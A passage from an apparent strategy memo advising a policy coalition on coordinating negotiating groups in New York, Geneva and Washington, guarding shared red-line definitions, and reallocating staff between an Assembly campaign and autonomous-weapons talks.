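The coalition can work on both orders at once, with separate groups in New York, Geneva and Washington and a smaller one for contacts with Chinese experts. The main danger is that these groups will gradually start negotiating different red lines. Four people should therefore maintain the shared text, and no group should accept a change to a definition without their agreement. The coalition should also settle in January which words it will give up and which it won't, because otherwise its members will have that disagreement late at night during the negotiations.

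In July the coalition can move about half of its Geneva staff to the Assembly campaign. Staff working on autonomous weapons stay until the expert group's session ends in early September, then decide whether to leave based on the conditions they published beforehand.

Both groups need the reserve because a serious accident could open a forum that looked closed, and someone would then have to drop everything else to supply a draft.
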